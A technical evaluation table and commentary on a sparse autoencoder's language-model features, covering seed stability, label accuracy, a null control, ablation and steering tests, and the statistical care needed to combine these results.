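| Reconstruction | Explained variance 0.90. | The dictionary approximates the activations well. This supports no label. |
| Seed agreement | Four more runs with new seeds and data order. A match needs encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7. Of 16,000 live features, 8,800 (55%) matched in all four runs, 4,000 (25%) in one to three, 3,200 (20%) in none. Of the 4,000 rarest, 1,000 matched in all four. | The training recipe finds about half the features regularly. Rare features are much less dependable. |
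| Quick label score | Detection score for every live feature. Feature 4,117 scored 0.86. | The score is hard to interpret without the full test. |
| Full label test | 400 random live features, new passages. To pass, a label must fit 80% of activating passages, and the feature must be active on 80% of passages written to fit the label. 212 passed (53%). 96 labels were too narrow, 60 too broad, 32 both. Passes by quick score: 161 of 230 at 0.85 or above, 51 of 170 below. | About 48% to 58% of all labels would pass. With a quick score of at least 0.85, the chance is about 70%; below that, about 30%. |
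| Null control | The full label test on 400 features from a randomised copy of the model. 100 passed (25%). | An accurate label is only weak evidence that training produced the feature. |
| Effect on output | 60 features drawn at random from the 212. 15 passed both ablation and moderate steering, 12 only steering, 6 only ablation, 27 neither. Ablating 4 of the 15 also harmed an unrelated task. | Fifteen labels have good support as descriptions of what the feature does. Eleven of those features are candidates for editing. |
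| Known failure | Feature 4,117, "legal citations", was active on 31 of 50 Bible references. The new label, "abbreviated references with numbers", is untested. | The old label is too narrow. The new one is a hypothesis. |
| Outside check | Another team recomputed the explained variance (0.90) and repeated the full label test with a different judge (209 passes). No outsider has retrained the dictionary. | The arithmetic is sound, and the overall pass rate depends little on the judge. |
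| Not tested | Languages other than English, passages over 1,000 tokens, text written to evade a feature, concepts without a feature. | Nothing either way. A missing feature doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. |

The seed results are weaker evidence about a single feature than they look. The 95% interval for four matches in four runs starts at $0.025^{1/4} \approx 0.40$, so a feature that matched every time might still appear in only 40% of future runs. By the same calculation, a feature that never matched might still appear in up to 60% of them.

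Readers also have to be careful when they combine lines. The 60 features in the output test were a random sample of those that had passed the label test, so about 0.53 × 0.25 = 13% of live features, or 2,100, would probably pass both. Multiplying by 55% to add seed agreement would assume that stable features do no better than others on the remaining tests. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, masking stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than masking others did, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption. The publishers could let readers check it by releasing all the results for each feature in one file. Because only 60 features had the output test, the file would still identify only 15 of the estimated 2,100, and anyone who wanted to edit the model with another one would have to run the output tests first.
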